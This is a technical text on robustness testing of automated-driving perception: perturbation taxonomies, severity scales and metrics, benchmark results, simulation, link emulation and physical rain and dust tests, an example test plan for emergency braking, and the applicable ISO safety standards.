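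Detection thresholds help explain this. If a network gives a distant car a score of 1.0 and each factor lowers the score by 0.6, detection confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.60 with one factor and to 0.45 with both. A system with a threshold of 0.5 detects the car in both separate tests and misses it in the combined one. Adding the separate effects can also overestimate the combined effect. If an obstruction hides the car completely, a distorted windscreen cannot make the result worse.

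Possenti and colleagues classify perturbations of cameras, lidars and radars by root cause into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these, which they call synergistic faults. An insect stain is an environment fault, listed in the same entry as mud, and packet loss is a software fault. A free toolkit implements the list in 94 routines that insert faults into recorded data, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. It labels every disturbed frame with the fault, the affected part and the severity.

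This is the most useful of the three lists for a vehicle with several sensors, but it has gaps. The software category covers only the sensor's own software and the manufacturer's driver software, so a developer has to add the switch in the packet-loss example. The nine routines for combined faults come from pairing entries in the list rather than from observed cases. Otherwise, the toolkit inserts at most one fault per frame, so it does not directly support testing an insect stain in low sun.

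Possenti and colleagues also show only examples, disturbing one frame from each sensor without measuring how much any detector's performance drops. For some of the lidar pictures, they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one that hid the most distant points. The pictures therefore illustrate what a fault can look like without showing how much harm it typically does.

### Severity levels and the scores built on them

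The usual way to grade perturbations comes from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They took the test images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and applied 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to them. Each kind has five severity levels, which are fixed steps of increasing strength. A classifier assigns one class to each image, and its error is the share of images it gets wrong. The corruption error for one kind of damage *c* is

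*CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅)/(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)*

Here *E₁* to *E₅* are the tested network's errors at the five levels, and *A₁* to *A₅* are those of AlexNet, an older network used as a reference. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of *CE(c)* over all 15 kinds. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average.

If a network's error rates at five increasing fog densities are 30, 35, 45, 60 and 80%, they add up to 250. If AlexNet's add up to 400, the network's corruption error is 62.5%. The network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet, but that doesn't make it reliable, since it still misclassifies four out of five images in the densest fog.

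In the same year, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied the 15 kinds of damage to object detection, including street images from Cityscapes. They compared each detector with its own performance on clean images instead of with a reference network. For one kind of damage, the retained performance is

*R = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅)/(5·P₀)*

where *P₀* is the score on clean images and *P₁* to *P₅* are the scores at the five levels. A detector with a clean mAP of 0.60 and a mean of 0.42 over the levels retains 0.42/0.60, or 70%. The standard detectors in that study retained only about 30 to 60%.

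Later benchmarks also grade perturbations by level, but the number of levels varies. Dong and colleagues use five for their lidar and camera tests, *Robo3D* uses three, and the toolkit by Possenti and colleagues uses four. "Level 3" is therefore the middle of the scale for Dong and colleagues but the top in *Robo3D*.

### What an average can hide

Two detectors can have the same retained performance and behave very differently:

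| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean of levels | Retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector A | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 70% |
| Detector B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 70% |

Detector A gets steadily worse, while detector B performs better up to level 4 and then fails almost completely. The average also weights all levels equally, regardless of how often each occurs on the road. If the five levels make up 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1% of the driving time with this perturbation, the weighted mean is 0.48 for detector A and 0.53 for detector B. Detector B is then the better choice for most drives, but only if the vehicle can recognise level 5 and slow down or stop, a condition that no single number, weighted or not, can show.

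Averaging over objects causes a similar problem. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 100 of them close to the car. With clean images, the detector finds 700 pedestrians, including 95 of the close ones. With dirty glass, it finds 490, or 70% as many. If 40 of these are close to the car, the detector finds only 42% as many close pedestrians as before, and these are the people it most urgently needs to find. A useful test report therefore gives separate results for each level and for near and far road users.

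### A benchmark of 32 image perturbations

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested how well such levels predict driving problems. They found 38 kinds of perturbation in the literature and kept 32, removing those that made driving images meaningless, such as turning the road upside down, and one blur effect that was too slow to compute during a simulated drive. To set the levels, they increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last strength before that point as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps.

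They ran two kinds of test. In the first, the segmentation network SegFormer labelled computer-generated street images. In the second, a small network called DAVE-2 steered a car and controlled its speed in two driving simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took too long. Each perturbation appeared on ten roads at five levels, which makes 50 drives per simulator. The table gives a selection of the results:

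| Perturbation | Segmentation, mean IoU | Segmentation, IoU at worst level | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Random bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 0.56 | 30% | 96% |
| Black patches | 0.65 | 0.64 | 58% | 66% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |
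| False colours | 0.50 | 0.34 | 24% | 82% |

The fog results are a real example of an average masking a collapse. SegFormer retained 85% of its score on average over the five levels, but only 44% at the worst one. The mean of the other four was about 0.63, so almost all of the loss occurred in a single step.

The black patches, which most resemble dirt on the lens, hardly changed the segmentation score, yet more than a third of the drives with them failed in both simulators. Random bright and dark pixels changed the score much more but led to fewer failed drives. The table does not show why, since the two tests used different networks and images. It does show that a developer cannot assume that perturbations ranked by segmentation score will rank in the same order for a system that steers.

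The results also differ between the two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to how the simulated cars move, because Udacity models wheel friction while Donkey Car uses a simpler calculation. But they also trained DAVE-2 separately for each simulator, so the network and its images may explain part of the difference.

The success rate also misses some poor driving. With motion blur, 84% of the drives in Udacity succeeded, but the measure of sideways jitter in these drives rose from 2.8% to 46%, an increase passengers would notice even while the car stayed in its lane.

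In a final experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained both networks on perturbed data and tested them in simulated weather. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog, from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, and from 0.66 to 0.72 in clear weather (the paper's table gives 0.718 for this last figure, but its text gives 0.78). The retraining images came from a street that was new to the network, and the researchers did not compare the results with retraining on clean images of that street. The new scenery may therefore explain some of the improvement, although the gains in fog and rain were roughly three and five times as large as the gain in clear weather.

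For DAVE-2, the paper reports its largest improvement in dark, overcast conditions, where the success rate rose from 5% to 85%. The 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, because the same table lists only seven failed drives for that figure, and the percentages and failures in every other row fit a total of 14 drives. With that correction, the gain is 35 percentage points, about the same as in rain, where the rate rose from 42% to 78%.

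### What a level corresponds to on the road

A severity level such as 3 has no unit, so nobody can tell from the number alone whether a car will meet it every week or never. The level needs to be tied to a measurable value, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, the share of the glass covered by dirt, or the share of packets lost on a data link.

The severity levels in a test can be much noisier than a working sensor, as with the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. In the published code, its standard deviation runs from 8% of the brightness range at level 1 to 38% at level 5, or 20 to 97 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The grey wall at night in the earlier example had a noise of 18 steps, which is below even level 1. A network that fails at level 3 may therefore still work well at night with an ordinary camera.

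Perturbation levels chosen by eye may not be comparable for a network. In the benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues, a person can only just understand the image at level 5. Fog and blur at this level are therefore comparable for people, but a network may depend on fine detail that people do not need, or may tolerate patterns that confuse people.

Stating the unit of a perturbation is not enough if the size of that unit depends on the sensor. The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues delays data by one, two, four or eight frames. The highest level delays data by 0.8 seconds for a camera that records ten frames a second, but by two seconds for their radar, which records four. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds and 28 metres in two seconds.

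Physical formulas help only if they describe the right part of the process. The toolkit's lidar fog weakens echoes by the usual exponential formula and deletes points beyond the visibility 3.912/*σ*, where *σ* is the attenuation coefficient. At 0.022 per metre, the cut-off is 178 metres. A sensor that can just detect a light-coloured object at 200 metres in clear air would lose it beyond 57 metres at the same attenuation, according to the range calculation in the section on lidar. The toolkit would therefore keep many points that this sensor could not measure. Possenti and colleagues state that the cut-off is a simple way to set the severity, not a model of the detection range. They have not calibrated any of the severity levels against degraded sensors, and they advise against using test results as quantitative safety figures.

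### Synthetic and real conditions compared

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the same SegFormer network on the same street with a simple fog filter and with a more detailed fog simulation. The filter lowers contrast and colour saturation over the image, while the simulated fog is part of the dataset's computer-generated scene. The network's IoU was 0.37 in the simulated fog and averaged 0.56 over the filter's levels, with only the strongest level reducing it below 0.37. The filter's average therefore greatly underestimates the loss in the simulated scene. Because that scene is also artificial, the comparison does not show whether the filter or the simulation is closer to real fog.

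Measurements by Tremblay and colleagues support the same conclusion for rain. Even at 200 millimetres per hour, artificial streaks and haze reduced YOLOv2's mAP by a smaller percentage than real rainy images from nuScenes did. The artificial rain had an extreme rate but lacked the drops on the lens and the dark scene. A scale based only on rain rate can therefore be too severe in that rate but too mild in the other conditions that accompany rain.

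The evidence for dirt is less direct. The dirt detector that Uřičář and colleagues trained only on generated dirt did much worse on real images than the one trained on real dirt, so the two kinds of dirt evidently differed in ways that affected that network. This does not show whether real dirt would degrade a pedestrian detector's performance more or less than generated dirt.

To check whether simulated dirt affects a detector as real dirt does, a tester could film the same street with two identical cameras, one of them behind a dirty pane. The tester would measure how much light the pane blocks and scatters at each point, apply these values to the clean images, and compare the detector's losses on the real and simulated dirt. If the losses match, the simulation can replace the pane in tests with similar dirt and light, but low sun would need a separate check.

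Choosing sensible levels also requires measurements from the road. A developer could record how much of the glass is covered on many drives and set the levels at the amounts of coverage that dirty cameras exceed half the time, a tenth of the time and a hundredth of the time. Data for this is slowly becoming available. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026), for example, includes analyses of sensor data from winter test campaigns and describes new laboratory methods for noise factors.

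### Stains that stay in place

A program that draws a new random pattern for every frame simulates a series of unrelated stains instead of a single one. This does not matter for single images. If a patch at a random position hides a particular pedestrian in 10% of cases, the detector misses that person in about 10% of the images, whether or not the patch moves between frames.

Moving a simulated stain to a new position in every frame makes a video test too easy. If the patch has a one in ten chance of hiding a pedestrian in each frame, it hides the person three times in a row in only one case in 1,000, so a tracker that bridges two missing frames almost never loses the person. A real stain stays where it is, and in one case in ten it hides a pedestrian on a collision course until shortly before the impact. The moving patch also inflates the results of networks that combine several frames,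 because each frame shows what the patch hid in the last.

The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues keeps the same random pattern for cracks in the lens and deposits on the protective window for as long as the fault lasts, but generates a new pattern in every frame for short-lived faults. Some routines combine fixed and changing patterns, for example to simulate a damaged lens with condensation. The toolkit also records the random numbers it used, so another tester can recreate the same patterns.

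Drops on a windscreen with wipers fit neither type. A realistic simulation has to add drops from frame to frame and then remove nearly all of them at once.

Packet loss can also be less random than it looks. In the example of two cameras that start sending at the same instant, the buffer overflows 4.1 milliseconds after the start of every frame. If the cameras send their images from top to bottom, the top sixth always arrives and the losses fall in the rows below, where the road and most pedestrians are. A test that scatters the same number of lost packets evenly over the image would miss this pattern.

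## Tests in the laboratory, on the vehicle computer and on the road

Adding an artificial stain to recorded images takes little work and is exactly repeatable, but the recorded car keeps to its original path whatever the network outputs. Driving with mud on the windscreen shows how the whole vehicle responds, but testers cannot apply the mud identically each time. Developers therefore combine several kinds of test, listed here from the least to the most realistic.

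| Test | What the tester controls | What the tester measures | What the test cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded data | Every pixel and lidar point | Change in the network's output | How one error leads to the next |
| Simulation | Traffic, weather, perturbation | Collisions, lane departures | How real sensors differ from simulated ones |
| Replay on the vehicle computer | Recorded data and its timing | Delay, computing load, lost frames | The car's response |
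| Live data altered in a moving car | Perturbation, route, speed | Steering, braking, failed drives | Whether real dirt or rain has the same effect |
| Physical rain and dirt | Amount of water or dirt, target, light | Sensor data and detections | Conditions the facility cannot produce |
| Public road | Route and time of day | Behaviour in real conditions | How the same drive would have gone with clean data |

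### Recorded drives and simulated ones

Small errors can look harmless in recorded data because they do not accumulate there. If a perturbation makes a steering network point the car 1 degree too far to the right at 20 kilometres an hour, the car drifts about 10 centimetres sideways every second and is half a metre off course after five seconds. The camera then records the road from an unusual position, and the network may steer even worse. In a recorded drive, the next image still comes from the original position, so the tester keeps measuring the same small error. Only a closed-loop test, in which the system's output moves the vehicle and so changes its next input, can reveal the drift.

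A simulator is the cheapest way to run such a test. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presented an early tool for fault injection, which means deliberately inserting errors, in a simulated driverless car. A network drove the car through the streets of the CARLA simulator using one front camera. The tool could alter sensor data, flip bits in the hardware, add noise to the network's weights, and delay, drop or reorder data between components. Jha and colleagues measured completed trips, traffic violations per kilometre, and the time from an error to the first violation, which is how long a safety monitor has to react. In preliminary experiments, violations rose significantly when the network's commands reached the car late. One of the delays was 30 frames, or two seconds at 15 frames a second.

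Later tools cover more sensors and faults. *S-RAF* (Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues, 2024) also uses CARLA to simulate dirt on cameras and lidars, faulty pixels, missing lidar beams and errors in the measured position and speed. Its model of camera dirt multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. This can only darken the image, so it cannot reproduce dirt that glows in low sun. Another tool, FADE, automatically searches for harmful camera and lidar faults.

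A tester can also change the list of objects that the planner receives, rather than the images. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in 9,661 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights and compared them with 8,695 undisturbed crossings. Missed vehicles, blind regions, invented vehicles, late data and errors in direction all significantly increased the odds of a collision. A gradual error in position reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. A developer can learn from such a test which perception errors are dangerous at this junction, but not how often a dirty lens causes them.

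### Lost packets and delays on a real link

A developer can test transmission errors by sending real camera data over a real link and disturbing the packets on the way. A common tool for this is NetEm, a part of the Linux operating system that delays or discards packets as they leave a computer. The developer has to disturb the packets before the receiver decodes them, because blacking out part of a decoded image would not show how an error spreads through compressed video.

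*VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for remote surgery, sets delay, variation in delay, packet loss and bandwidth in a single NetEm rule, so they take effect together. It produces bursts of loss with the Gilbert model, in which the link switches between a good state and a bad one. In the simplest version, every packet arrives in the good state and none in the bad one. If the average loss is *p* and a burst lasts *L* packets on average, the link leaves the bad state with probability 1/*L* after each packet and enters it with probability *p*/(*L*(1 − *p*)). For a loss of 0.01% in bursts averaging 100 packets, these probabilities are 1 in 100 and about 1 in a million.

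Cameras, encoders and receivers add delays of their own, so a tester cannot determine from the settings alone how old the images are when they reach the network. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) describes a driving loop that separately delays the video and the returning steering commands, then measures the actual delay of each.

Replaying a recorded link can also count waiting time twice, as described in *CloudEmu* (2026), a test set-up for vehicle video over mobile networks. Suppose a recording shows a delay of 120 milliseconds, 80 of which the packets spent waiting because bandwidth was short. If the tester sets a delay of 120 milliseconds and also limits the bandwidth, the packets queue again and arrive after about 200 milliseconds. The tester therefore has to subtract the waiting time from the recorded delay before replaying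 it.

NetEm cannot disturb a direct serial link, because such a link does not carry network packets. It also does not automatically reproduce the regular overflow caused by two cameras that send at the same instant. Testing this overflow requires the vehicle's own switch and both cameras.

### Seventy-two perturbations on one street

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested the same perturbations on recorded data, on a vehicle's computer and in a moving car. They used 41 camera perturbations with five severity levels and 31 lidar perturbations with three. The car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at 20 kilometres an hour on a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars partly in its lane. The drives with artificial perturbations used shorter sections of the street.

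The tests covered two separate driving systems. In the camera system, a small network with eight main layers converted each front image directly into a steering command. It had been trained on 150 drives on the same street. The lidar system removed the points on the ground, grouped the rest into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. This geometric method does not use a deep network, so the lidar results are evidence of how the planner responds to missing or false objects, but not of how robust a lidar detection network is.

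In the camera test, Lambertenghi and colleagues ran the network on 3,840 recorded images, with and without each perturbation, and compared the steering commands. The average error in the table is the mean squared difference between the commands over all five levels, with the steering wheel angle in radians. On the road, they started at level 5 and moved to a lower level after each failure.

| Perturbation | Average error | Largest difference in steering-wheel angle | Computing time per image | Result on the road |
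| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | 1.26 | 311° | 39.8 ms | Not driven |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 217° | 6.2 ms | Completed at level 5 |
| Splatter | 0.59 | 227° | 12.7 ms | Failed at levels 4 and 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 167° | 2.1 ms | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Objects pasted into the image | 0.25 | 235° | 5.9 ms | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | 11.0 ms | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
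| Pixelation | 0.10 | 168° | 0.5 ms | Failed at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 76° | 13.1 ms | Failed at level 5 |

Raindrops caused a larger average error than any perturbation listed below them in the table, yet the car completed the route even with raindrops at the highest level. With splatter at levels 4 and 5, the steering swung so strongly at the start that the drive could not begin. JPEG compression, pasted objects and glass blur made the car turn too sharply in a bend. With the high-pass filter, which keeps mainly edges and fine detail, the car hit an obstacle after 96% of the route.

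Of the 36 camera perturbations tested on the road, 15 caused at least one failure. The recorded data identified the worst of them, since all six with an average error above 1 caused failures at three or more levels. But some perturbations with small errors also caused failures, as the last five rows of the table show. Across all tested levels, the rank correlation between the error on recorded data and the failure rate on the road was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no connection.

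None of the five cases with the largest recorded error was among the five with the highest failure rates. This is weak evidence because the study comprised only 119 such drives. Most combinations of perturbation and level had a single drive, so their failure rate was either 0 or 100%. Dozens of cases tied for worst, and the choice of five among them was arbitrary. A second drive with the same perturbation could also have ended differently.

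The lidar results show an even weaker connection between detection on recorded data and driving performance. A simple rain model preserved 91% of the detections on recorded data, yet the drives failed at all three levels. Randomly thinning the scan preserved only 74%, but the car completed the route at the strongest level. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed that vehicles briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared during the drives. An average over all frames can hide such gaps, which the researchers suggest kept the planner from settling on a stable path.

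### What the vehicle computer has time for

A program that alters live sensor data has to finish before the next data arrives. Lambertenghi and colleagues replayed recorded data on the car's computer to find out which perturbations met their limits of 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 milliseconds per lidar scan. Five camera perturbations, including rain and fog, were too slow, as were 11 of the 31 lidar perturbations.

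The rain program took 39.8 milliseconds per image on average and up to 138. If it handled every image in order, it would fall steadily behind. After ten seconds, the network would be steering with images 1.6 seconds old, and the car travels 9 metres in that time. A failed drive would then reflect the delay more than the rain.

Two detailed snow models for lidar needed about 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the researchers wrote simple versions that took less than 4 milliseconds. These remove distant points at random according to the exponential attenuation law and add false points near the car. For fog and rain, the simple versions removed more detections than the detailed ones. This does not show that they are more realistic, because nobody had matched the severity levels of the two kinds of model or compared the models with real weather.

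### Artificial rain

In a rain hall, a tester can choose the rain rate, place a dummy at a known distance and repeat the measurement in the same light. The indoor facility at CARISSMA, a test centre in Ingolstadt, Germany, has a rain area 50 metres long and 4 metres wide. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes tests there with a radar, a lidar and a pedestrian dummy in rain of 16 and 98 millimetres per hour. Each measurement lasted five seconds. A car driving through this area at 50 kilometres per hour would spend only 3.6 seconds in the rain.

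Outdoor facilities offer more space but less control. *REHEARSE-3D* reports that the rain area at CARISSMA's outdoor track is up to 112 metres long at 10 millimetres per hour, but only 28 metres long at 50 millimetres per hour. By the attenuation values in the section on lidar, rain of 50 millimetres per hour removes about 21% of a lidar's signal over 28 metres, but 58% over 100 metres. A target 100 metres away is therefore much easier to detect in this test than in natural rain of the same intensity.

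Wind also makes the rain uneven. With the outdoor system set to 10 millimetres per hour, the measured rate varied between 8 and 14 within the first 80 metres and fell below 2 farther away. The settings can also be inaccurate. Xia and colleagues cite calibration measurements at PAVIN, a French rain and fog platform, where a setting of 175 millimetres per hour produced 139 and a setting of 17 produced 19.

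Xia and colleagues propose describing the rain along the exact path used in the test. They measured drop sizes and speeds at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared the results with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. Even in this small area, one suitable path corresponded to natural rain of 11.5 millimetres per hour and another to only 8.3.

Using different nozzles for different rain rates can distort a comparison between them. In an experiment cited by Xia and colleagues, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The researchers attributed this to the change of nozzles, which altered the size and distribution of the drops. Without that information, a reader might conclude that very heavy rain degrades lidar performance less than moderate rain. For this reason, operators at the Digitrans facility,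 a 600-square-metre outdoor rain area described in *The Rain Test Domain* (Feichtinger, 2025), measure drop size, intensity and evenness.

A wind tunnel adds the airflow of a moving car, which determines how drops hit the windscreen and run off it. Ordinary spray nozzles produce droplets of unrealistic size. *An Investigation of ADAS Camera Performance Degradation* describes a full-scale rain system built to avoid this problem in a tunnel at Ontario Tech University. The car stands still, so the test lacks approaching pedestrians and passing scenery.

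Testing with tyre spray requires a wet track and a second vehicle, because a garden sprinkler in front of a parked car cannot reproduce the moving cloud behind a lorry. Testers have to keep the water depth, both speeds and the gap between the vehicles constant, and use the same tyres each time.

### Test dust, mud and insect substitutes

Road dirt differs from place to place, so laboratories use standard test dust, a mineral powder with a specified range of grain sizes. Adding water turns it into artificial mud. The way testers apply the dust matters as much as its composition. The machine described in *Design and Performance Evaluation of a Dust Contamination Simulation Test Apparatus* automatically deposits dust in layers of uniform thickness.

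The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) has published ISO 24650, a standard test for sensor-cleaning systems. It covers dust, mud, frost, snow, mist and rain. In the final draft, the tester photographs the sensor's front surface when it is clean, after applying the dirt and after the cleaning cycle. Dirt scatters light from a lamp and shows up in the photographs, so a program can calculate how much of the surface the system cleaned. For example, if mud covers 80% of the surface before washing and 8% afterwards, the wash has cleaned 90% of the dirty area.

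By design, the test does not use the sensor's own data, and it does not show how well the sensor works after cleaning. According to the draft, the necessary cleanliness depends on the sensor and its task. The remaining dirt can therefore be dangerous even when the cleaning result is high. On a round window 30 millimetres across, a 4-millimetre stain covers only 1.8% of the surface, but it can hide a pedestrian, depending on its position. The standard also excludes continuous rain, because it would require an assessment from inside the sensor, and insects, because testers cannot apply them evenly.

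A substitute for insect stains has to suit the test. In a washer test, it has to stick like a real insect, and a measured drop of protein-rich paste, dried for a fixed time, is a reasonable choice. A test of the perception network requires only the right optical effect, which an opaque spot with a translucent rim, printed on clear film, can provide. The film is also easy to put back in exactly the same place. Neither method replaces a check with real insects, since their stains vary in size and transparency.

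Sim4CAMSens, a British project that ran from 2023 to 2025, combined laboratory, field and proving-ground tests of cameras, lidars and radars. According to TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026), the tests were meant to find out which disturbances affect the sensors and to collect data for checking simulated sensors against real ones. The lidar tests with clear and muddy drops mentioned earlier were part of this work. The project also developed a method for deciding how accurate a simulation needs to be for a given purpose, so that developers do not have to model every drop when a simpler pattern is enough.

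According to TechWorks, the project's *Report on noise factor analysis* (January 2026) also reviews existing test methods and standards for each of the three sensors, for combinations of sensors and for object detection, and the test protocols of the consumer safety programme Euro NCAP. Its winter data and laboratory methods complement each other because winter drives supply realistic disturbances, which laboratory tests can then vary one at a time.

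### Real mud and rain on the same street

Lambertenghi and colleagues also fine-tuned their steering network on the original images plus one copy of each with a randomly chosen perturbation. They then drove the full 450 metres with both versions of the network, three times in each real condition.

| Condition | Original network: completed drives | Fine-tuned network: completed drives |
| --- | --- | --- |
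| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original network had completed its drive with artificial raindrops at the highest level, but it failed in all three drives with real ones, after 35 to 61% of the route. Real drops may have distorted the view more, although the full route was also longer and had an additional curve. With artificial splatter at its two highest levels, the car could not start, whereas with real mud it covered 43 to 60% of the route. Neither artificial perturbation therefore predicted well how its real counterpart would affect the drive.

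Training with these imperfect imitations still helped. The fine-tuned network completed all 15 drives, while the original completed four. It also kept closer to the reference path in normal conditions, so part of the gain may come from more varied training in general. The researchers alternated the two networks during testing, so a change in the light is less likely to explain the difference.

Three drives per condition is a small sample, and all took place on the street where the training images came from, although in another season. The route had no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The network only steered, at well below the normal speed of town traffic, and did not have to detect pedestrians or decide when to brake. A larger network might respond differently to both the perturbations and the training. Nobody made a reproducible measurement of how much of the windscreen the mud or water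 covered.

### A test plan for emergency braking

Suppose a developer wants to test automatic emergency braking for pedestrians with one front camera. As in the earlier examples, the camera records 15 frames a second and sits 50 millimetres behind the windscreen. The car in the earlier braking example needed 16.2 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour, so the developer requires the system to confirm a pedestrian at least 20 metres away, which leaves a margin of almost 4 metres.

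Each perturbation has a weak and a strong setting:

| Perturbation | Weak | Strong | Physical method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dust | Film that passes 90% of the light | Film that passes 70% | Standard dust on the windscreen |
| Rain | 10 mm/h, one wipe every 4 seconds | 50 mm/h, two wipes a second | Sprinklers, with the rate measured along the path |
| Insect stain | 4 mm spot at a random position | Same spot in line with the pedestrian | Opaque spot on clear film |
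| Packet loss | One burst of 100 packets per approach | One such burst in every frame, in the rows that show the pedestrian | Packets deleted on the link |

At the average loss of 0.01% in the earlier example, a burst would occur only once every 29 seconds, so most six-second approaches would contain none. Forcing a burst into every approach saves time, but the resulting failure rate does not represent the rate on the road.

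Tests on recorded data use four perturbations, each set to none, weak or strong, which gives 3⁴, or 81, combinations. One is clean, eight contain a single perturbation and 72 contain two or more. If the developer has 200 recorded approaches of six seconds each, the full set comes to 1.46 million frames, which one computer can process in 27 hours at the camera's normal speed. The main result is the distance at which the system confirms the pedestrian.

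Suppose this distance is 45 metres with clean images, 36 with dust and 33 with rain. If the two losses add up, the distance with both dust and rain is 24 metres, still above the limit. If the measured distance is instead 17 metres, the combination fails even though each perturbation alone passes, and the combination should be included in every later stage.

A test with an insect stain in line with the pedestrian needs an additional pass criterion. In the earlier calculation, the stain's opaque core covered the full width of a pedestrian on a collision course until about 12 metres before impact. If the camera cannot confirm the person in time, the system has to report that this part of its view is blocked, so that the car can slow down or rely on another sensor.

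The developer then tests the system's braking in a simulator, using the 16 combinations in which each perturbation is either absent or strong. The developer varies the pedestrian's speed and starting point and records the number of collisions and the impact speed. The tests also include empty roads, because dirt and damaged frames could trigger unnecessary braking.

**Vehicle computer.** Next, the developer replays the camera data through the vehicle's own switch and records the age of each frame when the perception network receives it. If several cameras run on separate clocks, the test must run until their relative timing has drifted through every offset, which takes about 22 minutes in the earlier example. The software that adds the perturbations must process each frame within 67 milliseconds.

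On the test track, the testers approach a moving dummy five times in each of the 16 combinations, for a total of 80 drives. They apply the dust first, then the insect spot, and only then start the rain and the wipers. On real glass, rain turns dust into mud and a wiper can smear it, which a program that adds the two effects separately does not reproduce. The testers therefore photograph the glass before and after each drive, and clean the windscreen and renew the dirt before the next one. They also repeat the clean, dry approach at the start and end of each session to detect changes in the light. If dust and rain do much more harm on the track than in the recorded data, the developer corrects the simulated version and repeats the first stage.

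Finally, the system runs in ordinary traffic on public roads without control of the brakes, so that an error cannot cause a collision. A second camera of the same type records through a separate pane, which the driver cleans at every stop. The car logs photographs of the windscreen, the rain rate, wiper cycles and missing packets. When the system detects a pedestrian in the second camera's images but not in the first's, the developer adds both recordings to the test set for the next software version.

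## What has to be shown before a vehicle is released

Before selling a vehicle, the developer has to use the test results to show that the risk is acceptable. The evidence required depends on why the sensor data went wrong, because different standards apply to a broken cable, rain and a badly trained network.

### Which standard covers which cause

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A typical case is a worn connector that makes a camera link lose messages. The developer rates the severity of the possible injuries, how often the car is in situations where the malfunction could hurt someone, and how well the people involved could prevent the accident. Together, these ratings give a safety level from A to D, where D requires the most thorough design and testing. If a driverless car in city traffic stops detecting pedestrians,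 all three ratings are the worst possible and the level is D. If the car had an attentive driver who could usually brake in time, the level would be C.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when heavy rain obscures the view of a working camera. The developer has to reduce the risk from known triggering conditions and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, covers machine learning, including the choice of training data and the testing of trained networks.

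| What goes wrong | Main standard | What the developer has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A worn connector loses camera messages | ISO 26262 | The system detects the loss in time and the car reaches a safe state |
| Rain hides a pedestrian from a working camera | ISO 21448 | The remaining risk is acceptable |
| The training images included no dirty glass | ISO/PAS 8800 | Data and tests cover the intended conditions |
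| Someone designs a sticker that misleads the network | ISO/SAE 21434 | Protection matches the threat |

One event can fall under several standards. An insect stain is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, and the network's inability to recognise a blurred outline also falls under ISO/PAS 8800.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines the safety analysis of ISO 26262 with the security analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 and applies both to the five insufficiencies defined by Sämann and colleagues. Its entries for robustness cover only attacks, such as stickers, specially made objects and manipulated training images. The closest entry to dirt and rain is under generalization, where objects go undetected in unfamiliar conditions.

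A developer can't simply apply the attack ratings to dirt, because the security analysis rates how easily a person could carry out an attack, whereas for an insect stain the developer needs to know how often it occurs. The security and safety analyses can also differ on the same problem. In the security table, late output from the perception network is a low risk that developers can accept and monitor. In the safety table, a delay is listed as a reason the car may not brake in time, with no chance for the driver to step in. Pavlitska and colleagues based all ratings on their own judgement and considered only cameras.

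### A buffer that works but is too small

In the earlier example of packet loss, two cameras that send at the same instant overflow a 512-kilobyte buffer, although every component works as built. The overflow resembles a triggering condition because a coincidence sets it off. But ISO 26262 also covers systematic faults, which are design mistakes that every vehicle of the type shares.

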